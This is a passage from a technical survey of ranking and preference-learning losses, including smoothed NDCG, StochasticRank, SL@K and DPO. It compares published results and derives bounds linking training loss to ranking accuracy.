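Zhao and colleagues offer two explanations for the decline at low temperatures. One is that the smoothed metric develops plateaus with no gradient. The other is that many of the responses are about equally good, and forcing the model to make sharp distinctions between them lowers the probability of some good ones. In the second case, NDCG could keep rising while the responses got worse. The paper reports win rates but not the NDCG of the trained models, so readers can't tell whether the loss diverged from NDCG or NDCG diverged from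 response quality.

Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski measured NDCG when they tuned the temperature on search data. For both ApproxNDCG and NeuralNDCG, no temperature they tried between 0.01 and 100 did better than 1. Tuning on the test set slightly inflates the scores of both losses, but it makes the lack of any benefit from a lower temperature more striking.

### Score scale, ties and sampled lists

A smoothed metric depends on the scale of the scores, so a model can raise it without changing the order. Multiplying scorer A's scores by 22 raises its smoothed AUC at $\tau=1$ from 0.52 to 0.82. Shrinking the scores can also raise a smoothed metric. The worst order of the three pages from the earlier example has an NDCG of 0.54, but its ApproxNDCG is 0.66 if the scores are nearly equal.

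In *StochasticRank*, Ustimenko and Prokhorenkova remove this incentive by subtracting the part of the gradient that only rescales the scores. If $g$ is the gradient with respect to the list of scores $s$, training uses

$$g-\frac{g\cdot s}{\|s\|^2}\,s$$

The correction also lowers the variance, because it discards a direction that can't affect the exact metric. Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski used a cruder remedy, passing the network's output through a function that keeps every score between −1 and 1. NeuralNDCG did poorly without this step, which they applied to no other loss in their comparison.

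Ties cause an error that remains even as the temperature approaches zero. Suppose two pages with labels 3 and 0 have the same score. Under the pessimistic rule, which puts the less relevant page first, NDCG is 0.63. Random noise breaks the tie each way half the time, so the smoothed value tends to 0.82 as the noise shrinks. The error matters mainly for decision trees, which often produce ties. Ustimenko and Prokhorenkova correct it by shifting each item's noise downwards in proportion to its relevance, so that the more relevant of two tied items usually ranks lower.

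Recommender systems add a sampling error, because they usually train on a small sample of the catalogue. An item that ranks 50th among 8,360 has, on average, only 1.4 items ahead of it in a sample of 240. It therefore counts as one of the top few in a loss computed on the sample, although it contributes nothing to NDCG@20 on the full catalogue. In *Large-scale Stochastic Optimization of NDCG Surrogates for Deep Learning with Provable Convergence*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2022) designed training algorithms for smoothed NDCG and its top-$K$ version in which the computation per step depends on the batch size and not on the number of items. To make the method work for deep networks, they added an initial warm-up and blocked part of the gradient.

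### StochasticRank

Ustimenko and Prokhorenkova combined their corrections for scale and ties with two changes to the optimisation, and then measured what each part contributed. The first change concerns the gradient estimate. The score-function estimator multiplies the whole metric by random noise. StochasticRank instead takes each item $j$ in turn, holds the noisy scores of the other items fixed, and works out how far the metric would jump as $j$ overtook each of them:

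$$\frac{\partial}{\partial s_j}\,\mathbb E\big[M(s+\tau z)\big]=\frac1\tau\,\mathbb E\left[\sum_{k\ne j}\Delta M_{jk}\;\phi\!\left(\frac{s_k+\tau z_k-s_j}{\tau}\right)\right]$$

Here $\Delta M_{jk}$ is the jump and $\phi$ is the normal density. The noise on item $j$ no longer has to be sampled, so the estimate is bounded and less noisy. The second change adds random noise to the gradients and shrinks the model slightly at each step, which lets training escape local optima. Training then provably converges to the best value of the metric on the training data, in the limit of long training and little added noise. However, the bound on overfitting grows exponentially as the added noise falls.

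The table adds the components one at a time on Yahoo Set 1, a web-search dataset.

| Method | NDCG@5 |
|---|---|
| Score-function estimator | 70.74 |
| With the better gradient estimate | 71.89 |
| And the correction for scale | 74.55 |
| And noise to escape local optima | 74.68 |
| And the correction for ties | 74.92 |

Correcting for scale adds 2.66 points, more than the other three changes combined. Making the smoothed metric match the true metric at ties, the change that improves the approximation in the limit, adds 0.24. Most of the improvement on this dataset therefore came from better gradients for much the same objective.

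The full method also slightly outperformed its competitors. All the models in the next table are ensembles of up to 1,000 decision trees. WEB10K and Web30K are search datasets from Microsoft, and the figures are NDCG@5.

| Dataset | LambdaMART | LambdaLoss | SoftRank | StochasticRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Set 1 | 74.53 | 74.73 | 71.98 | 74.92 |
| Yahoo Set 2 | 73.87 | 73.89 | 73.91 | 74.15 |
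| WEB10K | 48.22 | 48.33 | 42.82 | 48.53 |
| Web30K | 49.55 | 49.45 | 43.46 | 49.59 |

SoftRank smooths the same metric. In this comparison, it used StochasticRank's gradient estimate but not the correction for scale, and it scored about six points lower than StochasticRank on the Microsoft data. On Web30K, StochasticRank scored slightly higher without the correction for ties (49.67) than with it.

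Ustimenko and Prokhorenkova also built a small test with two queries and three kinds of page, $a$, $b$ and $c$. In the first query, the pages have labels of 3, 2 and 1. In the second, $c$ has a label of 3 and $a$ has a label of 2. The order $a,b,c$ gives the best possible NDCG@3 across the two queries, 0.917. StochasticRank found this order, while LambdaMART, LambdaLoss and SoftRank all stopped at 0.903, the value for the order $a,c,b$.

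The paper calls 0.903 a local optimum, but swapping the last two pages of that order gives the best order, so a single swap can still raise the exact metric. LambdaMART's loss prevents it from making that swap. In the order $a,c,b$, swapping $a$ and $b$ would change the first query's NDCG by 0.213, while swapping $c$ and $b$ would change it by only 0.028. The loss weights each pair by this change, so the pair $a,b$ pushes $b$ down past $c$, and the pair $c,b$ is too weak to bring it back.

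### Comparisons on Web30K and Istella

Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski compared losses on Web30K and on Istella, another search dataset, using the same small transformer for every loss. The table gives test NDCG@5 for losses without a cutoff. ListNet is a softmax loss, and ListMLE maximises the Plackett–Luce probability of the correct order.

| Loss | Web30K | Istella |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralNDCG | 51.56 | 65.69 |
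| LambdaRank | 51.55 | 65.90 |
| ListNet | 50.75 | 65.62 |
| Squared error on the labels | 50.51 | 65.62 |
| RankNet | 49.84 | 64.57 |
| ListMLE | 49.81 | 59.85 |
| ApproxNDCG | 49.07 | 63.14 |

The two smoothed versions of NDCG are at opposite ends of the Web30K results. NeuralNDCG ties with LambdaRank, which doesn't use a smoothed metric, and ApproxNDCG does worse than a plain regression on the labels. On Istella, the regression is within 0.3 points of the best loss in the table. A transposed version of NeuralNDCG with a cutoff of 10 did slightly better on Istella, at 66.02, but no variant beat LambdaRank's best result by more than 0.12 on NDCG@5.

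In earlier work, Bruch, Zoghi and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks with ApproxNDCG, almost a decade after its publication, and reported in *Revisiting Approximate Metric Optimization in the Age of Deep Neural Networks* that it was superior empirically. Because the results conflict, the loss can't be judged separately from the network and the tuning.

A later rerun of NeuralNDCG supports that caution. Yang and colleagues, who introduced SL@K, say they closely followed Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski's set-up, but their NeuralNDCG scored 45.2 on Web30K and 58.2 on Istella, which was 0.7 and 4.7 points below ListNet. Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski gave a perfect score to every query with no relevant results, which may explain part of the difference between the two papers on Web30K. Istella has only 50 such queries, too few to matter. NeuralNDCG's score differs by more than six points between the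 papers, whereas the best few losses within either of the original columns differ by about one.

### Training with the cutoff used in the test

Search engines and recommender systems are often evaluated with NDCG@5 or NDCG@10, so a loss with the same cutoff should match the metric more closely. Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski trained models with three losses, with and without a cutoff, and measured NDCG@5.

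| Loss and dataset | Cutoff 5 | Cutoff 10 | No cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralNDCG, Web30K | 50.32 | 50.89 | 51.56 |
| NeuralNDCG, Istella | 65.32 | 65.65 | 65.69 |
| LambdaRank, Web30K | 48.70 | 49.66 | 51.55 |
| LambdaRank, Istella | 63.50 | 65.21 | 65.90 |
| RankNet, Web30K | 49.14 | 50.95 | 49.84 |
| RankNet, Istella | 64.45 | 65.75 | 64.57 |

The matching cutoff gave the lowest score in all six rows. Donmez, Svore and Burges had found something similar for web search in 2009. Li and colleagues write in their 2021 study of recommender systems that, in this earlier work, training on NDCG over the whole list led to significantly better NDCG@10 than training on NDCG@10 directly.

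A hard cutoff discards most of the pairs in a long list. Training lists in the Web30K experiment had up to 240 pages, which makes 28,680 pairs. Swapping two pages can change NDCG@5 only if at least one of them is in the top five, and only 1,185 pairs (4%) meet that condition. A relevant page in 40th place gets no training signal from comparisons with other pages outside the top five, including those it has to pass to get there.

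SL@K gave the opposite result. Yang and colleagues used it to train models at six cutoffs on two recommendation datasets, then tested each model at all six. The model trained with a given cutoff always scored best at that cutoff. The figures below are NDCG@5 on Health, a dataset of Amazon products.

| Training loss | SL@5 | SL@20 | SL@100 | Softmax, no cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDCG@5 | 0.1080 | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.0922 |

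Matching the loss's cutoff to the metric's matters much less than having a cutoff. Replacing the softmax loss with SL@100 accounts for 94% of the improvement, and moving the cutoff from 100 to 5 accounts for the rest. Part of the improvement may be unrelated to cutoffs, because SL@K gives less weight to positives with low scores, many of which are accidental clicks. When Yang and colleagues added false positives to the training data, SL@K's lead over softmax grew to as much as 24%.

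The two sets of results are compatible because SL@K's cutoff is soft. At the temperatures Yang and colleagues used, its weights stay between 0.1 and 1, so the loss emphasises the top of the list, but even a positive far below the threshold keeps a tenth of its influence.

SONG@K, the top-$K$ method of Qiu and colleagues, did far worse in the same tests. On Health, with a matrix factorisation model, SONG@20 scored an NDCG@20 of 0.065, compared with 0.126 for softmax and 0.139 for SL@20. Unlike SL@K, SONG@K keeps the estimated rank in the denominator. Yang and colleagues attribute its poor results to a few samples dominating the gradient, which they also found with LambdaLoss.

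### Training on a different metric

Li and colleagues tested directly whether the best way to raise a metric is to train on it. They trained matrix factorisation models on four datasets of academic papers, product reviews and Amazon purchases. Their losses were based on NDCG, average precision, reciprocal rank and rank-biased precision. Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant item. Rank-biased precision models a user who moves from each item to the next with probability $p$:

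$$\mathrm{RBP}=(1-p)\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,p^{\,r_i-1}$$

Each metric had a LambdaRank version and a version with sigmoid-based soft ranks. Li and colleagues then measured every model on every metric.

Training on reciprocal rank gave the worst results throughout, even when reciprocal rank was the test metric. Among the other LambdaRank losses, rank-biased precision with $p=0.95$ had the best average on all six test metrics, including the $p=0.8$ version of rank-biased precision. Training on the $p=0.8$ version, which concentrates on the first few items, gave the worst results of these other losses. Differences among NDCG, average precision and rank-biased precision were often small and varied by dataset.

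The best loss in the soft-rank group is revealing. Li and colleagues derived it from a bound on rank-biased precision, and it reduces to the sum of the soft ranks of a user's $m$ relevant items, minus a constant. Every pair of relevant items adds $\sigma(u)+\sigma(-u)=1$ to that sum, and the constant cancels exactly these terms:

$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{relevant}}(\tilde r_i-1)-\frac{m(m-1)}2=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{relevant}}\ \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{irrelevant}}\sigma(s_j-s_i)$$

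The right side is a smoothed count of misordered pairs, so this loss is smoothed AUC without the division by the number of pairs. It does not give extra weight to the top of the list, yet training with it gave a higher NDCG on average than training with smoothed NDCG, and the difference was statistically significant. Leaving out the division may contribute, since it gives more weight to users with many interactions. Those users gained most on three of the four datasets, and results for less active users did not get worse.

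Theory doesn't predict this result. In *Beyond Surrogates*, Pu and colleagues study how far a model can fall short on one metric when it is close to the best on another. In the earlier example with one right answer and 100 wrong ones, placing the right answer second lowers AUC by 0.01 but NDCG by 0.37. Conversely, the shortfall in AUC on such a list is never more than about 1.2 times the shortfall in NDCG. NDCG is therefore the safer target in the worst case. Their experiment on MovieLens film ratings is consistent with this. ListNet had an NDCG@10 of 0.243, against 0.235 for a pairwise loss, and almost the same AUC.

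They also prove that, with binary labels, a scorer that is optimal for the full-list version of a metric is also optimal for the version with a cutoff, though the reverse does not always hold. Training on the whole list would therefore be enough for a model that could reach the optimum, and a cutoff can only help models that fall short of it.

### Information or optimisation

The usual explanation for these results is that some metrics are more informative than others. Li and colleagues cite work that measures informativeness by how accurately one can infer the positions of the relevant items from a metric's value. Reciprocal rank depends only on the position of the first relevant item, while NDCG and average precision depend on the positions of all of them. A model trained with a loss based on an informative metric learns from every relevant item, which is like having more training data,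 so it may do better on new lists even by a narrower metric.

Zhao and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this account. Training on the full lists of eight responses gave a win rate of 64.3%. Training on NDCG@4, which ignores half of each list, gave 61.9%, so it lowered the win rate at least as much as training on lists of only four, which gave 62.9%.

Poor optimisation could produce the same pattern. For each relevant item, the soft-rank version of reciprocal rank multiplies together the chances that each other relevant item does not rank higher. Each user in Li and colleagues' training data had at least 20 relevant items. For a user with 20, the product has 19 factors. All scores are nearly equal when training starts, so each factor is about one half and the product is about 0.000002. If the list also contains 20 irrelevant items, the smoothed metric is about 0.000002 too, although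 the true reciprocal rank of a random ordering averages about 0.7. The loss is therefore nearly flat at the start of training, regardless of how much information the metric contains.

This flaw can't be the whole explanation, since reciprocal rank also did worst in the LambdaRank version, which has no such product. But better optimisation does help with this metric. On the four search datasets, StochasticRank trained on reciprocal rank beat LambdaMART adapted to the same metric by 0.8 to 2.1 points. Ustimenko and Prokhorenkova did not report the reciprocal rank of a model trained on NDCG, so we don't know whether it would have scored higher still.

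The papers compare losses by their test results, which can't show whether a model failed to fit its target or fitted it and generalised badly. An experiment could separate the two accounts by measuring the exact metric on the training lists as well as on new ones. It could compare, for example, a model trained on NDCG@5 with one trained on NDCG over the whole list.

| Measurement | If the cutoff discards information | If the cutoff makes optimisation harder |
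|---|---|---|
| Exact NDCG@5 on the training lists | higher with the NDCG@5 loss | lower with the NDCG@5 loss |
| Test gap as the number of training lists grows | closes | remains |
| Further training of the full-list model on NDCG@5 | training score rises, test score falls | both scores rise |

Each loss would need its own search over temperatures and learning rates, a correction for score scale, and several random starts. Without these, a poor result for NDCG@5 on the training lists might be due only to a badly chosen temperature. The second row also tests Qin, Liu and Li's large-sample argument, which implies that direct optimisation can't do worse than the alternatives once there are enough training lists and training finds the best scorer.

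## Preference agreement as a training loss

Preference accuracy has almost the same formula as AUC, and developers train for it with the same pairwise logistic loss. They fit a reward model by minimising this loss over pairs of responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also uses this loss, but trains a language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. The theory of AUC applies only partly here, because human preferences need not fit a single scale and the scores that DPO compares are not the probabilities with which the language model generates responses.

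### The Bradley–Terry model

The loss follows from an assumption about how judges choose. The Bradley–Terry model gives every response a quality $r(x,y)$ and makes the chance of preferring one response depend only on the difference in quality:

$$P(y^+\succ y^-\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$$

A difference of 1 means 73% of judges prefer the better response, and a difference of 2 means 88% do. The odds multiply under this model, so if A beats B by two to one and B beats C by three to one, A has to beat C by six to one.

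Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Taking the negative logarithm and averaging over the data gives

$$L(r)=\mathbb E\Big[\ln\big(1+e^{-(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))}\big)\Big]$$

This is the logistic loss for AUC, with the preferred response in place of the positive example and the rejected one in place of the negative. The only structural difference is that both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt changes neither the loss nor the accuracy.

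### How DPO turns the policy into a scorer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model and then trains the policy to earn a high reward while staying close to a starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The derivation of DPO, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, set out step by step, begins with that objective:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

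The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Writing out that average and collecting terms turns the objective into

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)+\beta\ln Z(x),\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Solving its formula for the reward gives $r=\beta\ln(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\ln Z(x)$. The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it drops out of the Bradley–Terry formula. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues put the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$, which gave the DPO loss:

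$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)=\mathbb E\Big[\ln\big(1+e^{-(s_\pi(x,y^+)-s_\pi(x,y^-))}\big)\Big],\qquad s_\pi(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The policy now doubles as a scorer, and its score for a response records how much likelier the response has become since training began.

### Two accuracies that are easy to confuse

Because DPO's score is a ratio, its preference accuracy, called relative accuracy here, measures how often training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. Likelihood accuracy measures how often the trained policy assigns the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one.

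Suppose the starting model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −100, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The table shows three policies that training might produce.

| Policy | Log-probability, preferred | Log-probability, rejected | DPO loss | Raised relative to the start? | Likelier response? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −120 | −100 | 0.693 | tie | rejected |
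| First | −118 | −110 | 0.263 | yes | rejected |
| Second | −130 | −122 | 0.263 | yes | rejected |
| Third | −115 | −118 | 0.096 | yes | preferred |

All three policies have perfect relative accuracy on this pair, but only the third makes the preferred response more likely than the rejected one. Under the second policy, both responses have become less likely, but the loss is the same as under the first because it depends only on the difference between the two responses. The probability they lost has gone to other responses, which the pair contains no information about.

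### A bound on the shortfall in accuracy

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, apply the theory of consistency to relative accuracy, with half credit for ties. Let $f$ be any function that compares two responses to a prompt, with a positive value meaning that it prefers the first. Write $L^*$ for the lowest possible loss of any such function and $\mathrm{acc}^*$ for the highest possible accuracy. Then

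$$\mathrm{acc}^*-\mathrm{acc}(f)\le\sqrt{2\,\big(L(f)-L^*\big)}$$

Suppose that, for a single pair, a share $\eta$ of judges prefers the first response and the model predicts $q=\sigma(f)$. If the model picks the less popular response, it loses $2|\eta-\tfrac12|$ in accuracy. This loss is at most $2|\eta-q|$, because $q$ and $\eta$ lie on opposite sides of one half. The excess loss on the pair is the KL divergence between $\eta$ and $q$, and Pinsker's inequality bounds $|\eta-q|$ by the square root of half that divergence. Together, these steps give the bound for one pair, and averaging over pairs preserves it because the square root is concave.

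Wills and colleagues present this bound as a standard consequence of the theory of logistic loss. It has the same weakness as the square-root bound for AUC, since an excess loss of 0.02 allows accuracy to be 0.2 below its maximum. On noisy preference data, the resulting guarantee can be very weak. If judges split 75 to 25 on every pair, the lowest possible loss is 0.562 and the highest possible accuracy is 75%. For a reward model with a loss of 0.60, the bound guarantees an accuracy of only 48%, which is worse than guessing. A calculation specific to that split gives a stronger guarantee. Each misordered pair has an expected loss of at least 0.693, which is 0.131 above the minimum. The model can therefore misorder at most 29% of the pairs, so its accuracy is at least 61%.

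Limited data weakens the guarantee further. Wills and colleagues also bound the excess loss of a network trained on $n$ pairs, with scores clipped between $-B$ and $B$. One term in the bound accounts for random variation in the sample. For $B=2$, 100,000 pairs and 95% confidence, that term is 0.035, which is enough by itself to allow a shortfall in accuracy of 26 percentage points.

### Preferences that fit no single scale

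The bound covers functions that judge each pair separately. A reward model or a DPO policy is more restricted, because it gives each response one score and compares the scores. Around any three responses, the differences between scores must cancel:

$$\big(s_A-s_B\big)+\big(s_B-s_C\big)+\big(s_C-s_A\big)=0$$

The log-odds of real preferences don't have to cancel like this. Wills and colleagues call the sum of the log-odds around a triangle its curl. They define triangle-curl, $\mathcal I$, as the average squared curl over random triples of responses, and prove that it is zero exactly when the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

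Three responses can form a cycle in which 70% of judges prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. Each preference has log-odds of 0.85, so the curl, which is their sum around the cycle, is 2.54. The logistic loss is lowest when all three responses have the same score, which gives 50% accuracy on pairs of different responses. Scoring A highest and C lowest would give 57%. A model that judged each pair separately could reach 70%.

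Curl always raises the minimum loss but only sometimes lowers accuracy. Preferences can have curl even without a cycle. Suppose 70% of judges prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer A to C. From the first two comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model would predict that 84% prefer A to C, because the odds multiply. The scores that minimise the loss predict 64% for the first two comparisons and 76% for the third. This leaves an average excess loss of 0.008, which no choice of one score per response can remove, but the scores rank the responses correctly and achieve the best possible accuracy.

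Wills and colleagues give upper and lower bounds on the minimum excess loss. A large enough network can bring the excess loss down to about $\mathcal I/24$ or lower. If all the true and predicted preference probabilities stay between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, no network can bring it below $\delta^2\mathcal I/6$. In the cycle example, if each comparison draws two of the three responses at random, with repeats allowed, triangle-curl is 1.44 and the bounds place the minimum excess loss between about 0.02 and 0.06. The actual value is 0.055. Nobody yet has a practical way to estimate triangle-curl from a preference dataset, and the paper lists this as future work.

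### Why the guarantee fails within a class of models

Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They compare a model with the best model in its own class, such as all networks of a given size with bounded weights, and prove that a tiny excess loss on this measure guarantees nothing about accuracy. They make three assumptions about the class:

- For any pair of responses and either preference between them, some model in the class gets the order right.
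- The class includes a model that gives every response the same score.
- However small a number $\varepsilon$ one chooses, there is some pair of different responses that no model in the class separates by more than $\varepsilon$. Two near-synonymous answers are the natural example.

The proof uses only one such pair and works like the earlier AUC example with two nearly identical items. If every judge prefers the same response and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the best model in the class has a margin of at most +0.01. The table also includes a model that puts the pair in the wrong order.

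| Model | Margin | Logistic loss | Excess over best in class | Excess over best of all functions | Accuracy, half credit for ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in class | +0.01 | 0.688 | 0 | 0.688 | 1 |
| Equal scores | 0 | 0.693 | 0.005 | 0.693 | ½ |
| Wrong order | −0.01 | 0.698 | 0.010 | 0.698 | 0 |

As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the excess loss over the best model in the class goes to zero for all three models, but their accuracies don't change. A bound on the accuracy shortfall that held for every dataset would have to allow a shortfall of 1, the largest possible, at an excess loss of zero.

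Mohri and Zhong's theorem also holds if ties get half credit. They use the model with equal scores and a tie rule that counts its answer as wrong. With half credit, that model falls short by only one half, but the first assumption guarantees that the class also contains a model with the wrong order, which falls short by 1 under any tie rule. The excess logistic loss of this second model is at most $\varepsilon$, because $\ln(1+e^{\varepsilon})-\ln(1+e^{-\varepsilon})=\varepsilon$.

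This doesn't contradict the bound of Wills and colleagues, because the two papers measure the excess from different starting points. An unrestricted function could separate the pair by any margin and reach a loss of nearly zero. Relative to that loss, the model with the wrong order has an excess of 0.698, for which the square-root bound permits a shortfall of 1.18. A developer whose training has converged knows that the loss is close to the best this model and training method can reach, but the guarantee fails when the excess is measured from that best loss. To know the excess over all possible functions, the developer would need to know how much the judges disagree.

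It is less clear how far the negative result applies to language models. Mohri and Zhong argue that networks are continuous and so satisfy the third assumption. But a class whose scores can grow without limit violates it, since scaling up any model that orders a pair correctly eventually separates the pair by more than $\varepsilon$. For such a class, they prove that if there are finitely many pairs, the labels never conflict, and some model orders every pair correctly, then larger scores drive the loss to zero, which also eliminates the errors. Fine-tuning lies between these cases. Nothing caps the scores in principle, but short training runs and methods that adjust only a small set of added weights keep them from growing far.

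The hard pairs in the proof are also nearly identical, so a mistake on one often matters little to a user. There are exceptions, such as two sets of instructions that differ only by the word "not".

### The ranking accuracy of tuned models

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi et al., 2024) measured likelihood accuracy, which it calls ranking accuracy, on open models of the time tuned with RLHF or DPO. Most scored below 60% on common preference datasets. The table shows the results on AlpacaFarm, a dataset with several judgements per pair. The last column gives the median accuracy, over a range of values of $\beta$, that perfect training on those judgements would produce.

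| Model | Likelihood accuracy | Using average log-probability per token | After perfect training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 54% | 99% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 53% | 99% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 54% | 93% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 53% | 99% |

The first column is below 50% because judges tend to prefer longer responses, and every extra token lowers a response's total probability. Averaging over tokens removes most of the effect of length, but the models are still only slightly better than chance. Some of the remaining gap may be because the developers had tuned these models on other data.

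In a controlled experiment, Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. The loss fell steadily, but when the validation loss reached its lowest point, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the starting model had ranked incorrectly. Accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

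Let $c$ be the starting model's log-probability for the rejected response minus that for the preferred one, so $c$ is positive when the starting model ranks the pair incorrectly. The policy gives the two responses equal probability when the difference in their DPO scores is $\beta c$. Chen and colleagues prove that the policy ranks the pair correctly exactly when the loss on that pair is at most $\ln(1+e^{-\beta c})$.

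| Starting model's error $c$ | Loss needed to flip the pair, $\beta=0.1$ | Strength of the push at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.474 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The last column is the slope of the logistic loss, which shrinks as the score difference grows. An error of 20 is easy to reach in a long response, since an average difference of 0.1 per token over 200 tokens is enough. By the time such a pair is about to switch to the right order, the slope has dropped to a quarter of its initial value. Pairs already in the right order have been lowering the average loss throughout.

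Even perfect training would leave some pairs in the wrong order. If a share $\alpha$ of judges prefers $y^+$, the best policy for both RLHF and DPO satisfies

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(y^+\mid x)}{\pi^*(y^-\mid x)}=-c+\frac1\beta\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

With $c=20$ and $\beta=0.1$, a 75% majority moves the log-ratio from −20 to −9, so the rejected response remains far more likely than the preferred one. A 90% majority would move it to +2. The algebra behind DPO holds whichever response $\pi^*$ favours, and DPO and RLHF have the same optimum if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the policy is flexible enough. Yang and colleagues argue from cases like the 75% majority that the two methods are equivalent only when the starting model is good enough, which seems too strong. Their condition determines whether the shared optimum makes the preferred response more likely than the rejected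 one.

These models are old, but the threshold follows from DPO's formula and doesn't depend on the model. The threshold doesn't show whether likelihood accuracy matters for the quality of a model's output, and Chen and colleagues do not recommend likelihood accuracy as a measure of quality.

### Losses with a margin

One response to these results is to demand more than a correct order. Mohri and Zhong show that if every model in a class separated every pair by at least $\gamma$, the shortfall in accuracy would be at most the excess logistic loss divided by $\beta\gamma$, in cases where one model can be the best on every pair at once. No continuous network can meet this condition if its preference between two responses ever changes with the prompt, because the difference in scores has to pass through zero on the way. They therefore put the margin in the loss. Their method, structure-aware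 DPO (SA-DPO), scales it with the distance $d$ between the two responses:

$$L_{\mathrm{SA}}(\pi)=\mathbb E\Big[\ln\big(1+e^{-(s_\pi(x,y^+)-s_\pi(x,y^-)-\kappa\,d(y^+,y^-))}\big)\Big]$$

The distance can be one minus the cosine similarity of the responses' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The required margin is then small for paraphrases and large for very different answers. SimPO, an earlier method, uses one fixed margin for all pairs and leaves the starting model out of the score.

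The table gives ranking accuracy on test pairs, averaged over five runs. Mohri and Zhong split the pairs at the median distance into distinct and ambiguous ones.

| Data and model | Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Llama-3-8B | distinct | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| UltraFeedback, Llama-3-8B | ambiguous | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| UltraFeedback, Llama-3-8B | most ambiguous fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
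| Argilla DPO-Mix-7k, Qwen2.5-7B | distinct | 77.4% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Argilla DPO-Mix-7k, Qwen2.5-7B | ambiguous | 72.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |

When the Qwen models answered conversational prompts, PairRM, a model that judges pairs of responses, ranked SA-DPO's answer above DPO's in 58.5% of comparisons.

The improvement is consistent, but the theory doesn't explain it well. The guarantee for a loss with a margin includes an extra term for how far the class falls short of the margin. In the example with the near-identical pair, a margin of 1 makes that term 0.99, so the bound is as uninformative as before. Mohri and Zhong also say that ordinary DPO forces synonyms apart and that SA-DPO relaxes this requirement. But ordinary DPO has no margin, so at the same $\beta$ SA-DPO's loss on any given policy is at least as high as DPO's. In a test on 100 pairs of synonyms, DPO stalled at a loss of 0.17,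 while SA-DPO reached 0.003 and separated the synonyms more widely, by about 6.3 against 1.7. Something other than a relaxed margin must have caused that difference.

They also recommend losses that penalise large errors more steeply. In a test with a margin of 1 on Anthropic's data, training with DPO's logistic loss gave an accuracy of 71.6%, compared with 94.5% for a squared loss and 99.7% for a cubic hinge loss, $\max(0,1-m)^3$. Near-perfect agreement with human judgements probably means the model has memorised the pairs, including the mislabelled ones. The cubic loss is especially sensitive to bad labels because its slope is 48 on a pair misordered by 3, while the logistic loss's slope never exceeds 1.

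SA-DPO's margin ignores which response the starting model favours, so it doesn't target the pairs that DPO fails to flip. Yang and colleagues designed two losses that do. Write $\delta_\pi$ for the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. DPO's loss depends on $\beta(\delta_\pi-\delta_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which rewards any improvement on the starting model. Their E-CPOC loss, in the limit of a sharp margin, depends on

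$$\beta\big(\delta_\pi-\max(\delta_{\mathrm{ref}},\gamma)\big)$$

When the starting model ranks a pair wrongly, its error no longer lowers the target, so the push weakens only once the preferred response is more likely than the other by about $\gamma$. In the earlier example with $c=20$ and $\beta=0.1$, the push would be at least 0.5 when the two responses are equally likely, compared with 0.12 under DPO.

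CPO, the related loss that they tested most directly against other methods, adds a margin proportional to $1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+)+1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-)$. This formula can't be literal for whole responses, since a log-probability of −100 would give a margin above $10^{43}$ before scaling. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CPO won 32.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user prompts, compared with 28.9% for DPO and 30.0% for SimPO. CPO's 90% interval overlaps SimPO's but not DPO's. On AlpacaEval 2, after a correction for length, CPO scored 26.6%, DPO 25.1% and SimPO 25.9%.

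### NDCG losses on ranked responses

Many preference datasets contain several graded responses per prompt, and reducing them to one pair discards information. NDCG can use the whole list, with responses in place of web pages and grades in place of relevance labels.

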